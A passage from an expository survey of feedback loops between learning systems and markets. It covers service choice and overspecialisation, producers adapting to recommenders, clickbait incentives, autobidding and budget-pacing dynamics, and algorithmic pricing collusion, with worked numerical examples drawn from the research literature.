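More choice can also fail to help users when services aim for market share. In *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026), platforms pick models from a shared pool instead of training their own. In one example, two platforms pick different models, and users get an average quality of 0.85. When a third model enters the pool, both platforms switch to it and the average falls to 0.84. This small fall could not happen if the platforms picked models to give users the best choice overall.

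### Learners that know only their own users

Total risk counts each model's errors only on the people who use it. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) also looked at how each model performs on everyone else. In their setup, users arrive one at a time, and each picks a service at random with probability ζ and otherwise picks the one with the lowest loss. Only the chosen service updates its model, by taking one gradient step on that user's loss.

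A step based on one unusual user can raise total risk, so the argument of Dean and colleagues no longer holds in every round. Su and Dean prove that the steps still move in a direction that lowers total risk on average. A user about to switch has the same loss at both services, so total risk hardly changes when a tiny change in a model makes that user switch. The average step therefore has the same direction as it would if nobody switched. If the steps shrink in proportion to 1/t, the models converge to points where total risk has zero slope.

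In an experiment by Su and Dean, services predicted whether people in Alabama had jobs, and users always picked the best service. As the number of services increased, they became more accurate on their own users and less accurate on the whole population. Su and Dean ran the simulation longer when there were more services, so each had time to converge. This probably explains why adding services kept improving users' predictions here but not in the experiments of Ginart and colleagues. Users who chose well also got better predictions when the services trained separately than when they all trained on everyone's data, because shared data led every service to the same model. When users often chose at random, sharing the data worked better.

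*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of general accuracy overspecialisation. In its model, each user has a permanent favourite service, perhaps out of habit or brand loyalty. Users go to their favourite with probability τ and otherwise to the service with the lowest loss for them. A learner therefore gets data from its loyal users and from anyone else it serves best. Much as before, the models converge because the average update lowers the sum of the learners' losses on the users they see, but that sum doesn't include a learner's loss on people it never sees.

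They prove that when τ is at least one half, a learner's loss on the whole population can end up arbitrarily high, even though a single model would do well on everybody. Their example has two groups and one feature, x, with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is Cx in group 1 and −x in group 2. Each learner predicts a multiple of x and is one group's favourite.

Let C be 9, and let group 1 be 1% of the population. Learner 1 then settles on 9x and learner 2 on −x, and each predicts its own users perfectly. On the whole population, learner 1 has an average squared error of 99, because its prediction is off by 10x for 99% of people. The best single model has an error of 0.99. Learner 1's own data can't show this error, because nobody in group 2 uses learner 1.

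Everyone in this example gets a perfect prediction, which makes the result less alarming. The error of 99 would matter only if people from group 2 had to use learner 1, or if learner 1 were meant to attract them. The ratio of 99 to 0.99 is one divided by group 1's share of the population, so in this example only a learner that serves a very small share of people can do so badly.

If users follow habit less than half the time, there may be several equilibria, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Simulations with τ = 0.3 still showed large gaps between individual learners and a model trained on everyone's data. In one test, with five learners on the Alabama employment data, the worst learner was right for 47% of the population, compared with 79% for the model trained on everyone. On MovieLens, the worst learner had a squared error above 5.6, compared with about 2.95 for the model trained on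 everyone. In a third test, nine learners classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and each was the favourite for one product category. All nine did much worse across the full range of reviews than a model trained on every category.

### Training on competitors' predictions

A learner can't observe outcomes for people who never use it, but it may be able to get other learners' predictions for them. For example, a company could get predictions by opening an account with a competitor. Narang, Dean and colleagues call this probing. The learner draws a random sample of cases from the whole population, without their outcomes. It collects other learners' predictions for these cases, taking the median if it uses several learners, and treats the results as true outcomes. It then trains on data from its own users and, with a weight of p, on these predictions.

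With enough borrowed answers, the learner's loss on the whole population has an upper limit proportional to

(1 + 1/p)ε + B

where ε is the lowest loss that any single model could achieve and B is the mean squared error of the borrowed answers. Probing is therefore only as good as the learner's choice of whom to ask. The table gives three ways to choose, with one learner's results on the whole population before and after probing. There were five learners, and τ was 0.7.

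| Whom the learner asks | What this requires | Census accuracy | MovieLens squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All peers, taking the median | More than half are close to the best overall model | 52% to 77% | 4.7 to 3.1 |
| The market leader | One peer is good overall, and the learner knows which | 55% to 75% | 5.1 to 3.1 |
| For each case, the favourite service of such people | The learner knows people's favourites, and each peer has fitted its loyal users | 60% to 78% | 6.2 to 3.5 |

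In every case, probing closed most of the gap to a model trained on everyone's data. The last method can work even if no peer is good overall. It needed few borrowed answers, with accuracy on the Census data at about 68% with five and 78% with fifty. Probing also helped on the Amazon reviews, and on all three datasets it still helped when the learner sometimes asked the wrong peer. However, the researchers made up the users' loyalties. For the Census and MovieLens tests, they grouped people with similar features and gave each group its own favourite learner, so the learners' users may have differed more than real companies' customers do.

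Probing can also make a learner worse for its existing users. In the two-group example, learner 2 is a good market leader, with an error of 1 on the whole population. If learner 1 trains on learner 2's answers with p = 0.5, its model moves from 9x to about −0.8x. Its error on the whole population falls from 99 to about 1, but its error on its own users rises from 0 to about 96. Learner 2's answers dominate the training because learner 1 takes a step on one of them in every round, while one of its own users arrives in only one round out of a hundred. A smaller p would protect those users better, as would a model that could tell the two groups apart.

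Narang, Dean and colleagues studied only answers collected once, at the start. Errors might build up if learners kept copying one another as they changed. This is also a concern for language models trained on other models' output.

### Lower total risk but narrower models

In the better outcome of the three-group example, users' total error is 8, compared with 51 when there is one learner. But if each learner had to predict all three groups, the total error would be 72 for the learner at 2 and 136 for the learner at 10, so both are worse general predictors than the single learner.

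Which comparison matters depends on how easily people can find the service that suits them. Those who compare services and switch benefit from specialisation, but those who choose without good information, or who belong to a group new to the market, may end up with a model trained on hardly anyone like them. The same can happen when a service closes. If the learner at 2 shut down, groups 0 and 4 would have errors of 100 and 36 until the other learner retrained on their data.

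A company can't tell from its ordinary records how narrow its model has become, because its test data, like its training data, come from people who chose the company. It would need outcomes for a random sample of the whole population, including people who use its competitors.

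## Content producers who adapt to recommenders

In the previous section's models, people could move between services, but each group's data stayed the same. On a platform for videos, music or news, the data also depend on producers, who adapt their content to what the recommender promotes. For example, if short videos rise in the rankings, producers make more of them, viewers click on more of them, and the next version of the recommender trains on those clicks.

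Producers compete for the same viewers, so their joint response to a ranking rule is the outcome of a game among them. This game may have several equilibria or no stable one, which complicates including producers in the distribution map the way the first section included users. Most researchers who study the game hold the recommender fixed and work out what producers will make.

### Two groups of viewers and two producers

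In a small enough case, the ranking rule alone determines what producers make. A platform has equal numbers of football fans and cookery fans, and each of two producers makes one video. A football video keeps a football fan watching for an hour, but a cookery fan doesn't watch it at all. A cookery video does the opposite. A general-interest video keeps either kind of fan watching for 0.8 hours. All the videos cost the same to make, and the platform pays producers for viewing time. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a safe option similar to the general-interest video for its simulated producers.

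The table gives the hours a producer earns per pair of viewers, one from each group. The specialist column assumes that the rival makes something else, because if both producers made football videos, each would earn only 0.5 hours.

| Ranking rule | Specialist video earns | General video earns | What the producers make | Total viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each viewer | 1 | 0.8 | One football, one cookery | 2 |
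| Best match, but a random pick 10% of the time | 0.95 | 0.8 | One football, one cookery | 1.9 |
| Best match, but a random pick 50% of the time | 0.75 | 0.8 | Two general | 1.6 |

Random picks show a specialist video to fewer of its fans and to more people who won't watch it. A general video keeps the same number of viewers, because it gains as many in one group as it loses in the other. Producers switch to general videos once more than 40% of picks are random. They also switch if the platform shows everybody the video with the highest average appeal, since a specialist video's average appeal is only 0.5.

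When half the picks are random, viewers watch more of two general videos (1.6 hours) than they would of two specialist ones (1.5 hours). The producers are therefore responding sensibly, and the loss comes from the ranking rule.

### When producers specialise

In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in a richer model, which they call an exposure game. The model represents each viewer and each item as a list of numbers. An item's score for a viewer is the inner product of their two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries). The probability that a viewer sees an item is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the temperature. When τ is near zero, the top-scoring item gets almost all the exposure. A higher τ spreads exposure more widely, as platforms do when they want to explore.

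Producers choose items to maximise their exposure. They specialise when the recommender's temperature is low, meaning it explores little. At high temperatures, an item aimed at the average viewer is close to the best choice for every producer. Platforms that explore in order to offer more variety may therefore work against that aim, because producers who expect a lot of exploration have a reason to offer less variety. Calculations with recommenders trained on MovieLens and LastFM listening data also showed a strong link between exploration and the diversity of what producers would make.

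Exposure games have no production costs. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) adds them, and assumes the recommender always shows each viewer the best match. Each item is a vector p, whose direction is the item's genre and whose length ‖p‖ is its quality. A producer's profit is the number of viewers it wins minus a cost of ‖p‖^β, so a higher β makes it more expensive to be good at several things at once.

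Their condition for specialisation compares single items with mixtures. Take every item with ‖p‖ of at most 1, list its value to each of the N users, and raise each value to the power β. Call the set of these lists S, and let S̄ be S together with all weighted averages of its members. An equilibrium with a single genre exists exactly when

max over S of y₁y₂…y_N = max over S̄ of y₁y₂…y_N

Every symmetric equilibrium has several genres when a mixture of items gives a higher product of values across groups than any single item of the same cost. Suppose two groups have nothing in common, and an item's production cost is its Euclidean length raised to the power β. The best single item of length 1 is worth 1/√2 to each group, and raising both values to the power β and multiplying them gives 2^(−β). An even mixture of two specialist items gives ½ × ½, or ¼, so the single item does at least as well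 if β is 2 or less. Comparing production costs gives the same threshold. One video worth 1 to both groups costs 2^(β/2), while two specialist videos cost 2 in total. The combined video costs 1.41 when β is 1 and 4 when β is 4.

If the groups' tastes differ by an angle θ, the threshold is

β* = 2/(1 − cos θ)

The threshold for specialisation is 4 when the two groups' tastes are 60 degrees apart and about 15 when they are 30 degrees apart, so producers who face similar groups specialise only if costs rise very steeply. The number of producers doesn't change the threshold, but it affects the form that specialisation takes. With two groups and finitely many producers, the producers randomise over infinitely many blends of the two tastes rather than each picking one group.

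Producers can also make a profit by specialising in different genres, because they then compete less directly. If they all make the same genre, competition on quality drives profits to zero.

### Producers who never settle

The football and cookery producers reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises and nobody wants to change. Many such games have none. An example from Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, has three viewers and three possible items, with these satisfaction levels once numbers are put in:

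| | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Item B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Item C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

If each viewer sees the better of two producers' items, item B wins two viewers out of three against A, C does the same against B, and A does the same against C. Whichever producer is behind switches to the item that beats the rival's, so the two keep switching forever.

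Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no fair ranking rule that always shows something can guarantee a pure equilibrium in every such game. A rule is fair here if it never shows a viewer a worthless item, treats equally good items alike, decides for each viewer separately, and shows the best item more often than the others.

To keep producers from adjusting their content endlessly, the Shapley mediator, a recommender named after a method for dividing a joint payoff, sometimes shows nothing. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items that satisfy the viewer at least that much. If there are none, it shows nothing. Under this rule, producers who keep making changes that raise their own exposure always reach an equilibrium.

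This stability may leave viewers much worse off. In the football and cookery case, with pay per display, the Shapley mediator leads both producers to make the general video. Viewers see nothing a fifth of the time, and total viewing falls to 1.28 hours. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz show that viewers' losses have no limit in general, although the same is true of showing the best match. The mediator suits advertisements better. If viewers would rather see nothing, the best possible total satisfaction is at most four times what they get at equilibrium, and numerical calculations put the limit at 1.76 times.

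### How much viewers lose

Content can keep changing without viewers losing much. Yao and colleagues bound the loss for a recommender that shows each viewer the K most relevant items. The viewer picks one, partly at random, and its producer earns the satisfaction it provides. The price of anarchy is here the best possible total satisfaction divided by the total at the worst equilibrium, so a value of 2 means that competition wastes half. If r measures how random viewers' choices are, then

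price of anarchy < 1 + 1/c, where c = (b + 1) ln(b + K) / [(b + K)(ln(b + K) − ln K)] and b = e^(1/r) − 1

Since c is never below 1, viewers never lose more than half of the satisfaction they could have had. The bound falls as the list gets longer or choices get more random. It is 1.84 for five items with r = 0.1, and 1.28 for ten items with r = 1. The proof relies on each producer earning at least c times the satisfaction that would be lost if that producer left, so anyone who could add a lot for viewers has a reason to do it. If producers use no-regret learning, the bound also holds in the long run for the average over past rounds, even if they never settle on a strategy.

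The guarantee depends on how the platform rewards producers. If it rewards exposure, counting every view the same, the loss has no upper limit when K is 1 or choices are hardly random. In the football and cookery case, every video earns one view per pair of viewers, whatever the rival makes. If the general video costs even slightly less to make, both producers make it, and viewers lose a fifth of their viewing time under a perfect ranking. Yao and colleagues get much larger losses by adding a group who will watch anything but never enjoy it much. Producers who could make excellent videos for enthusiasts chase this group's views instead.

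Paying for engagement has its own problem, because people also engage with things they dislike. In Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, creators choose an amount of quality, which costs 1 per unit, and an amount of clickbait, which costs γ per unit, with γ below 1. Both raise engagement. A viewer's benefit is

quality − clickbait/t + α

where t is the viewer's tolerance and α is the benefit of content made without effort. Viewers leave if the benefit falls below zero. With two creators, identical viewers, free clickbait and α = 1, the formulas give:

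| The platform ranks by | Average quality viewed | Average benefit to viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random order) | 0 | 1 |

When a platform ranks content by engagement, creators add clickbait until viewers are about to leave, so viewers would be better off with a random order. But if viewers differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, ranking by engagement can be better for them than a random order. It can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality would, because creators who each target one kind of viewer invest less in quality.

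Quality and clickbait rise together in this model, since only good content can include a lot of clickbait without driving viewers away. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users. They used an author's apparent anger to measure clickbait and the number of favourites to measure quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But anger may attract favourites regardless of quality, so the correlation is weak support for the theory.

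They also find that quality falls as clickbait takes more effort to produce, because creators must put more of their effort into it to compete. They conclude that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, which makes gaming easier. This would not necessarily help viewers. With t = 1 in the example above, raising γ from 0 to 0.5 cuts average quality from 0.67 to 0.14, but viewers' average benefit rises from 0 to 0.08 because creators use less clickbait.

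### When the recommender retrains too

The models so far give the recommender a fixed ranking rule, and most treat viewers' tastes as known. A real recommender has to learn those tastes from the content that producers have already made.

Suppose that the football and cookery producers have made only general videos for a year. Everybody has watched the same kind of video for the same amount of time, so the data don't show who likes football, and the recommender can only rank by average appeal. With 10% random picks, a new football video would reach 5% of football fans and earn 0.05 hours instead of 0.8. Nobody makes one, so the recommender never gets the data that would correct its ranking. Retraining then produces the same ranking, although the platform would have kept its specialist videos if it had started with them. A real platform would have some other evidence of tastes from searches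 and subscriptions, but its viewing data would still show less about them when its content is less varied.

Zhang (2026) reports a case in which an outside intervention broke such a pattern, though among viewers rather than producers. A short-video platform ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. Zhang suggests that the campaign revealed strong demand for the promoted content, which ordinary use had not revealed, and that the recommender learned to supply it.

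Errors in the learned tastes also matter more when producers respond to them. Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, study a recommender that estimates each user's tastes from noisy ratings, with a penalty λ on large estimates. A high λ suppresses noise but blurs individual tastes. With a fixed catalogue, the estimates only have to put existing items in roughly the right order. But producers who compete for a high estimated match build the errors into what they make. In every setting tested on MovieLens and Amazon data, the best λ for users was lower when producers adapted. The recommender learns only once in this model, before the producers respond.

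*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) treats users, creators and the recommender as parts of one changing system. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), creators get feedback only from the users the recommender sends them, so a ranking can change a creator's opinions by changing the audience. There are still no general results on whether retraining settles while producers adapt. The reflexivity test could in principle include producers as extra players, but it assumes smooth responses, and a producer who switches abruptly from football to general videos violates that assumption.

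### Producers on several platforms

Many producers post the same video on more than one platform, which connects the platforms' recommenders even if they share no viewers. Suppose 90% of viewers use a platform that picks videos at random half the time, and the rest use one that always shows the best match. A specialist video gets 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.775 hours, less than the 0.8 a general video gets. The larger platform's ranking rule therefore leads producers to make general videos, so the smaller platform receives general videos too and its recommender trains on them.

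Producers can instead move their effort to platforms with better terms. Andres, Rossi and Tremblay (2023), in *YouTube 'Adpocalypse'*, studied creators who used both YouTube and Patreon, where fans pay by subscription. After YouTube changed its moderation policies, these creators shifted their effort towards Patreon, and their audiences followed, with more memberships, comments and likes there. Toxicity on Patreon also rose. YouTube's data would show only that some of this content had disappeared.

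### Producers who use generative AI

Generative AI lowers the cost of making content and shifts it towards what the model tends to produce. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) examines whether a platform can counteract this by paying a fixed amount to creators who meet a threshold. At equilibrium, some creators always use AI, and none strictly prefers to work by hand, though some may be indifferent. The paper also proves that no such payment restores the original mix of content unless the AI model reproduces that mix exactly, which is impossible in practice.

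The result applies to one family of payment schemes and describes the mix of content, not viewers' satisfaction. It still means that cheap content changes the training data of a recommender that retrains on clicks, even if the platform pays people to make something else.

### How producers have responded in practice

Several large experiments have measured whether producers respond to exposure. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, reports one in which a short-video platform in Asia randomly chose creators with fewer than a thousand followers and raised their videos in the rankings. These creators got 265.65% more exposure than the control group and made 5.87% more videos, with no loss of quality. The models predict an increase in output, but this one was small relative to the increase in exposure.

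A few producers may respond much more strongly than the average. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, analysed an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in which Twitter showed some users' posts more often for two weeks. Each extra like, reply or retweet increased the average user's time on Twitter over the next two weeks by about 8.4 seconds. For the most responsive 1%, the increase was more than two minutes. Users also wrote more tweets. Models in which every producer optimises may therefore describe only a small minority well, although on many platforms a small minority gets most of the views.

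These experiments can't show what would happen if a platform boosted everybody. Mummalaneni and colleagues point out that an equal boost for all would leave the ranking unchanged. The gains in the experiment came partly at the expense of users outside the boosted group, the same kind of interference that affects A/B tests of recommenders.

Changes to a whole platform give better evidence on what producers choose to make. Instagram began promoting video over pictures in May 2022. Bauer and Soulié (2025), in *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, followed 23,283 posts by 20 French news outlets from February 2022 to April 2023. Engagement with video posts rose by 45% relative to picture posts, and the outlets increased the share of posts with video by an average of 5%. Most of that increase came after Instagram said in July 2022 that it would reconsider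 the change. The outlets seem to have needed months to adapt, so a platform that retrains every week would retrain many times before producers caught up. The study had no unaffected outlets for comparison, so part of the shift may reflect a general move to video.

Pay can change the subject of content as well as its format. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, studied this using a YouTube rule that let videos above ten minutes carry more advertising breaks, and a tool for placing those breaks that was introduced in November 2015. Across more than 15,000 German YouTubers and over a million videos, the chance to run more advertisements cut the production of mainstream content by about 20 percentage points. Viewers find advertising annoying, so a YouTuber who adds more of it risks losing them to a similar channel, and a niche has fewer similar channels. This fits the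 prediction of Jagadeesan and colleagues that specialisation softens competition, but it doesn't test their cost threshold.

Recommendations may change supply through what producers watch as well as through the audience they get, and none of these models include the first effect. In January 2021, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, removed a random 15% of the most popular creators from the recommendations of a tenth of a large video platform's users. Over eight days, these users watched 1.34% less than a control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos. A plausible reason is that people are more willing to post when the competition they see looks less daunting.

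### Choosing what to reward

A platform that judges rankings by short-run viewing will tend to neglect the supply of videos. Hu and colleagues report a second experiment in which the platform hid half of small creators' videos from some viewers. Average watch time rose by 0.33%, but it fell among the most active viewers, who prefer more variety. These results don't include the loss of videos that small creators would stop making if the platform did the same for all viewers. Zeng and colleagues estimated a model in which the platform values both viewing and uploads, and for several groups of users the best policy was to recommend less popular creators.

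Exploration can help if the platform uses it as a trial instead of a permanent policy. The platform that is stuck with general videos could ask both producers for specialist ones and rank them at random for a week. Total viewing would fall from 1.6 hours to 1, and each producer would earn 0.5 instead of 0.8. By the end of the week, the recommender would have data on which viewers like which videos. If it then picked only 10% of videos at random, viewing would rise to 1.9 hours and each producer would earn 0.95, so everybody would make up the first week's loss in two more weeks. Permanent random ranking would drive both producers back to general videos.

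*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) finds that subsidizing creators with exposure is worthwhile even for a platform that already knows everything about its viewers. In the paper's model of an advertising-funded platform, the most profitable algorithm shows people some content they would be better off skipping, because exposure motivates its creators to produce more. This algorithm still differs from the one that is best for viewers. The platform can't observe everything viewers value, so it can't turn all of their benefit into advertising revenue, and this distorts both what creators make and what people watch.

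## Advertisers and sellers whose software learns from the market

Advertisers pay for many of these platforms. When someone opens a page, the platform auctions the advertising space on it, and most advertisers now leave the bidding to software that learns from past auctions. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how the auctions worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A model estimated the chance that the user would click on each ad. The platform multiplied this estimate by the advertiser's bid per click and gave the best places to the ads with the highest scores. An advertiser paid only when somebody clicked, and the price was the lowest bid that would have won the same place.

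Suppose two advertisers each bid $1 per click. Users would click on ad A 4% of the time and on ad B 2% of the time, but the platform's model predicts 1% for A. B wins every auction, so the platform collects no new data on A, and retraining leaves the estimate at 1%. If A's software then raises its bid above $2, A wins and pays $2 per click. After the platform retrains on those clicks, its estimate for A rises to 4%, and A pays only $0.50 per click to beat B. A's higher bid changed the platform's training data, and the resulting lower price changes the data that A's software learns from next.

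Errors in either direction can enter the data this way. *Exploration in Online Advertising Systems with Deep Uncertainty-Aware Learning* (2020) describes the loop that kept A out. *AIE* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which advertisers bid so high that users see irrelevant ads, and the low click rates on those ads distort the training data.

The platform also tends to pick ads whose click rates it has overestimated. If two ads both have a true rate of 2%, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1.5% or 2.5%, the winner's estimate is 2.5% in three cases out of four and averages 2.25%. *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising* (Suzumura, 2022) shows that selection bias in such an auction stops advertisers from maximising their profit by bidding what a click is worth to them. In a live test, training one model on the data for all advertisements greatly reduced the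 bias.

According to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), an ad bidder's model trains only on auctions the bidder won but has to make predictions for every auction the bidder might enter. One remedy is to give more weight to unlikely wins. But the chance of winning depends on rivals' bids, so these weights go out of date when rivals retrain their models.

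Ordinary logs can easily mislead someone who tries to work out these effects. Bottou and colleagues took 4,000 Bing pages and measured how often users clicked on the second ad:

| Model's estimate for the second ad | Estimate for the top ad below 15% | Estimate for the top ad 15% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| High | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| All pages | 6.2% | 7.5% |

A strong top ad appears to help the ad below it in the bottom row, but to hurt it in the other two. The most likely explanation is that people who want to buy something click more on every ad, which raises the overall figure. Another hidden cause could reverse the conclusion again. A randomised test would help, but Bottou and colleagues think it is probably impossible to control for users and advertisers at once, because each auction involves several advertisers.

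### Pacing a budget

Autobidding means that an advertiser states a goal and some limits, and software turns them into bids. *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026) calls it the prevalent way to manage campaigns. A common limit is a budget. Software that bid the full value in every auction might spend a day's budget by noon, so it scales all its bids down by a common factor and adjusts that factor as it goes. This is budget pacing. Gaitonde, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions*, analyse the following rule:

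bid = value / (1 + μ)

new μ = μ − ε × (target spending per round − actual spending)

Here μ starts at zero and stays between zero and a fixed cap, and ε is the step size. If the software overspends, μ rises and the bids fall.

Bids under this rule may never settle, even with two bidders. In an example adapted from *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (Chen, Kroer and Kumar, 2021), the platform sells one slot per round to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Bidder 1 values the slot at $1, has no budget limit and always bids $1. Bidder 2 values it at $10 but can spend only an average of 25 cents per round. Bidder 2 spends four times its target when it bids more than $1 and nothing when it bids less. Its μ therefore climbs to about 9, where its bid is about $1, and then rises by 0.75ε after each win and falls by 0.25ε after each loss. Bidder 2 wins one round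 in four and meets its spending target on average, but its bid never stops changing.

A pacing equilibrium avoids this by specifying both a scaling factor for each bidder and how each slot is divided among the tied highest bidders. Nobody exceeds their budget, and anyone with money left over bids their full value. In the example, bidder 2 bids exactly $1 and gets a quarter of the slots. Every such market has a pacing equilibrium, but Chen and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-complete, the same difficulty as finding a stable model above the retraining threshold.

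Their proof uses the second-price rule, under which the winner of a slot pays the runner-up's bid. A bidder's spending on a slot it always wins therefore depends on the runner-up's scaling factor. They combine many slots so that this spending reproduces the costs in any two-player game of a type whose Nash equilibria are already known to be hard to find. *Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2025) proves that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard for any allowed error below one third. With an error of 0.3, for example, each bidder only has to spend 70% of its budget or bid at least 70% of its value.

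We shouldn't expect pacing software to reach an equilibrium quickly in every market. Earlier work proved that it converges quickly when bidders' values are independent of one another and spending responds strongly to the factors that scale their bids, but Chen and colleagues doubt that real markets meet these conditions. In first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid, pacing equilibria are easy to compute.

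Gaitonde and colleagues found a guarantee that doesn't need convergence. They use liquid welfare, which counts the value each bidder wins, up to its budget, and adds these amounts. If everybody uses their rule for T rounds, expected liquid welfare is at least

½ × the best possible − a term that grows roughly like √T

so the last term becomes negligible per round. The guarantee holds for first-price and second-price auctions and for Bing's type of auction, even if advertisers want the same users.

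A bidder whose μ stays above zero must be spending close to its target, because underspending would push μ down to zero. It therefore contributes nearly its whole budget to liquid welfare, which is the most it could contribute under any allocation. A bidder whose μ is zero bids its full value, so when it loses a slot, someone else pays at least that value. The value these bidders miss is therefore no more than the platform's revenue, which is no more than liquid welfare. The best possible liquid welfare is then at most about twice the actual liquid welfare, whether or not the bids settle.

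Half of the best liquid welfare is a low guarantee, but no better one is possible, even at an equilibrium of a single truthful auction. Low regret for every bidder does not on its own guarantee any particular share. In simulations with Bing data, Adam, another common learning method, gave bidders lower regret than the pacing rule but produced less liquid welfare.

### Chasing a target return

Many advertisers set a target return, such as as many purchases as possible at an average cost of no more than $2. It can then make sense to bid more than a slot is worth, because a bargain on one slot pays for a loss on another. Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024), in *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, study software that multiplies all of a bidder's values by a factor mᵢ of at least 1 and adjusts it by

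dmᵢ/dt = value of the slots won − payment for them

with values scaled so that the target is to break even. The factor rises when the bidder has a surplus and falls when it has a deficit.

In their two-bidder example, bidder 1 values slot A at $2 and slot B at $1, and bidder 2 values them the other way round. As long as neither factor is more than twice the other, each bidder wins its preferred slot and pays the other's bid for it:

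dm₁/dt = 2 − m₂ and dm₂/dt = 2 − m₁

The factors would stop changing if both reached 2, where each bidder pays $2 for a slot worth $2. But subtracting one equation from the other shows that any gap between the factors grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time. If they start at 1.1 and 1.0, the gap is 0.27 after one unit and 0.74 after two. Bidder 1's higher bids make slot B more expensive for bidder 2, whose software then bids less, which makes slot A cheaper for bidder 1. In the end, bidder 2's factor is 1 and bidder 1's is at least 2. Bidder 1 gets both slots for $3, their full value to it, and bidder 2 gets nothing, although it values slot B twice as much as bidder 1 does. If bidder 2 had started slightly ahead, the outcome would have been reversed.

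Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two bidders always settle if each slot is a tiny part of the total and the factors stay bounded. Three bidders may not settle. Suppose they form a ring in which each one's second choice is the next one's favourite. If bidder 1 bids more, bidder 2's favourite slot becomes more expensive, so bidder 2 bids less. Bidder 3's favourite then becomes cheaper, so bidder 3 bids more. That makes bidder 1's favourite more expensive and pushes bidder 1 to bid less, so the bids cycle. In a ring of four, an increase by bidder 1 pushes bidder 1 to bid even more, and the bidders settle into alternating high and low factors. Simulations with four and five bidders showed this difference between even and odd rings.

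Whether the bids settle also depends on the auction's payment rule. In a simulation with two linked rings, the bids cycled under second-price rules but settled once the winner's own bid made up more than about 15% of the price. Under pure first-price rules, this software always settles at a scaling factor of 1, although scaling all bids equally may not be the best strategy in such auctions.

In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show that the bids can also be chaotic. They design markets in which the bidding factors imitate Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic voltages. Competition only lets one bidder push another's factor down, but imitating the circuit also requires upward influences. To create these, they add a bidder whose factor stays close to 3 minus another's, so that when one falls, the other rises. Small errors in measuring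 such a market grow exponentially, which makes its long-run path practically impossible to predict.

The chaos among hedge funds described earlier arose because the learning rate was too high for the funds' combined influence. In these markets, chaos can occur even when the software adjusts continuously, but this requires a carefully built market, and neither paper shows how often real markets resemble one. When the software adjusts in large steps, two bidders and two slots are enough for chaos, although two bidders settle under continuous adjustment.

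As with the hedge funds, the long-run average is predictable even when the path is chaotic. If a bidder's factor stays bounded, its average surplus approaches zero and the advertiser hits its target over time. Gaitonde and colleagues report that later work extends their guarantee of half the best liquid welfare to bidders with target returns. All these results assume that the software knows what each slot is worth and leave out the retraining of click models, so there is still no comparable theory of the full loop between the platform's model and the bidders' software.

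### Software that sets prices

Sellers' software learns from sales that depend on rivals' prices, much as in the two-firm pricing example. Economists have mainly asked whether such software ends up charging more than competitive prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which each firm's software used Q-learning. The software keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given each combination of recent prices. After each round, it updates the entry for the price it charged, using the profit it made and the table's estimate of future profit. It also tries random prices, but less often over time.

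With two firms, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then forced one firm to cut its price for one round. The other firm cut its price too, and both gradually returned to their earlier prices. The firm that cut its price first usually lost money overall, although nobody had programmed the software to punish price cuts.

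The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public authority. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to rivals. Most of these abrupt changes came in 2017, when the software became widely available. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the study used adoption by the rest of a station's brand to predict whether that station adopted it.

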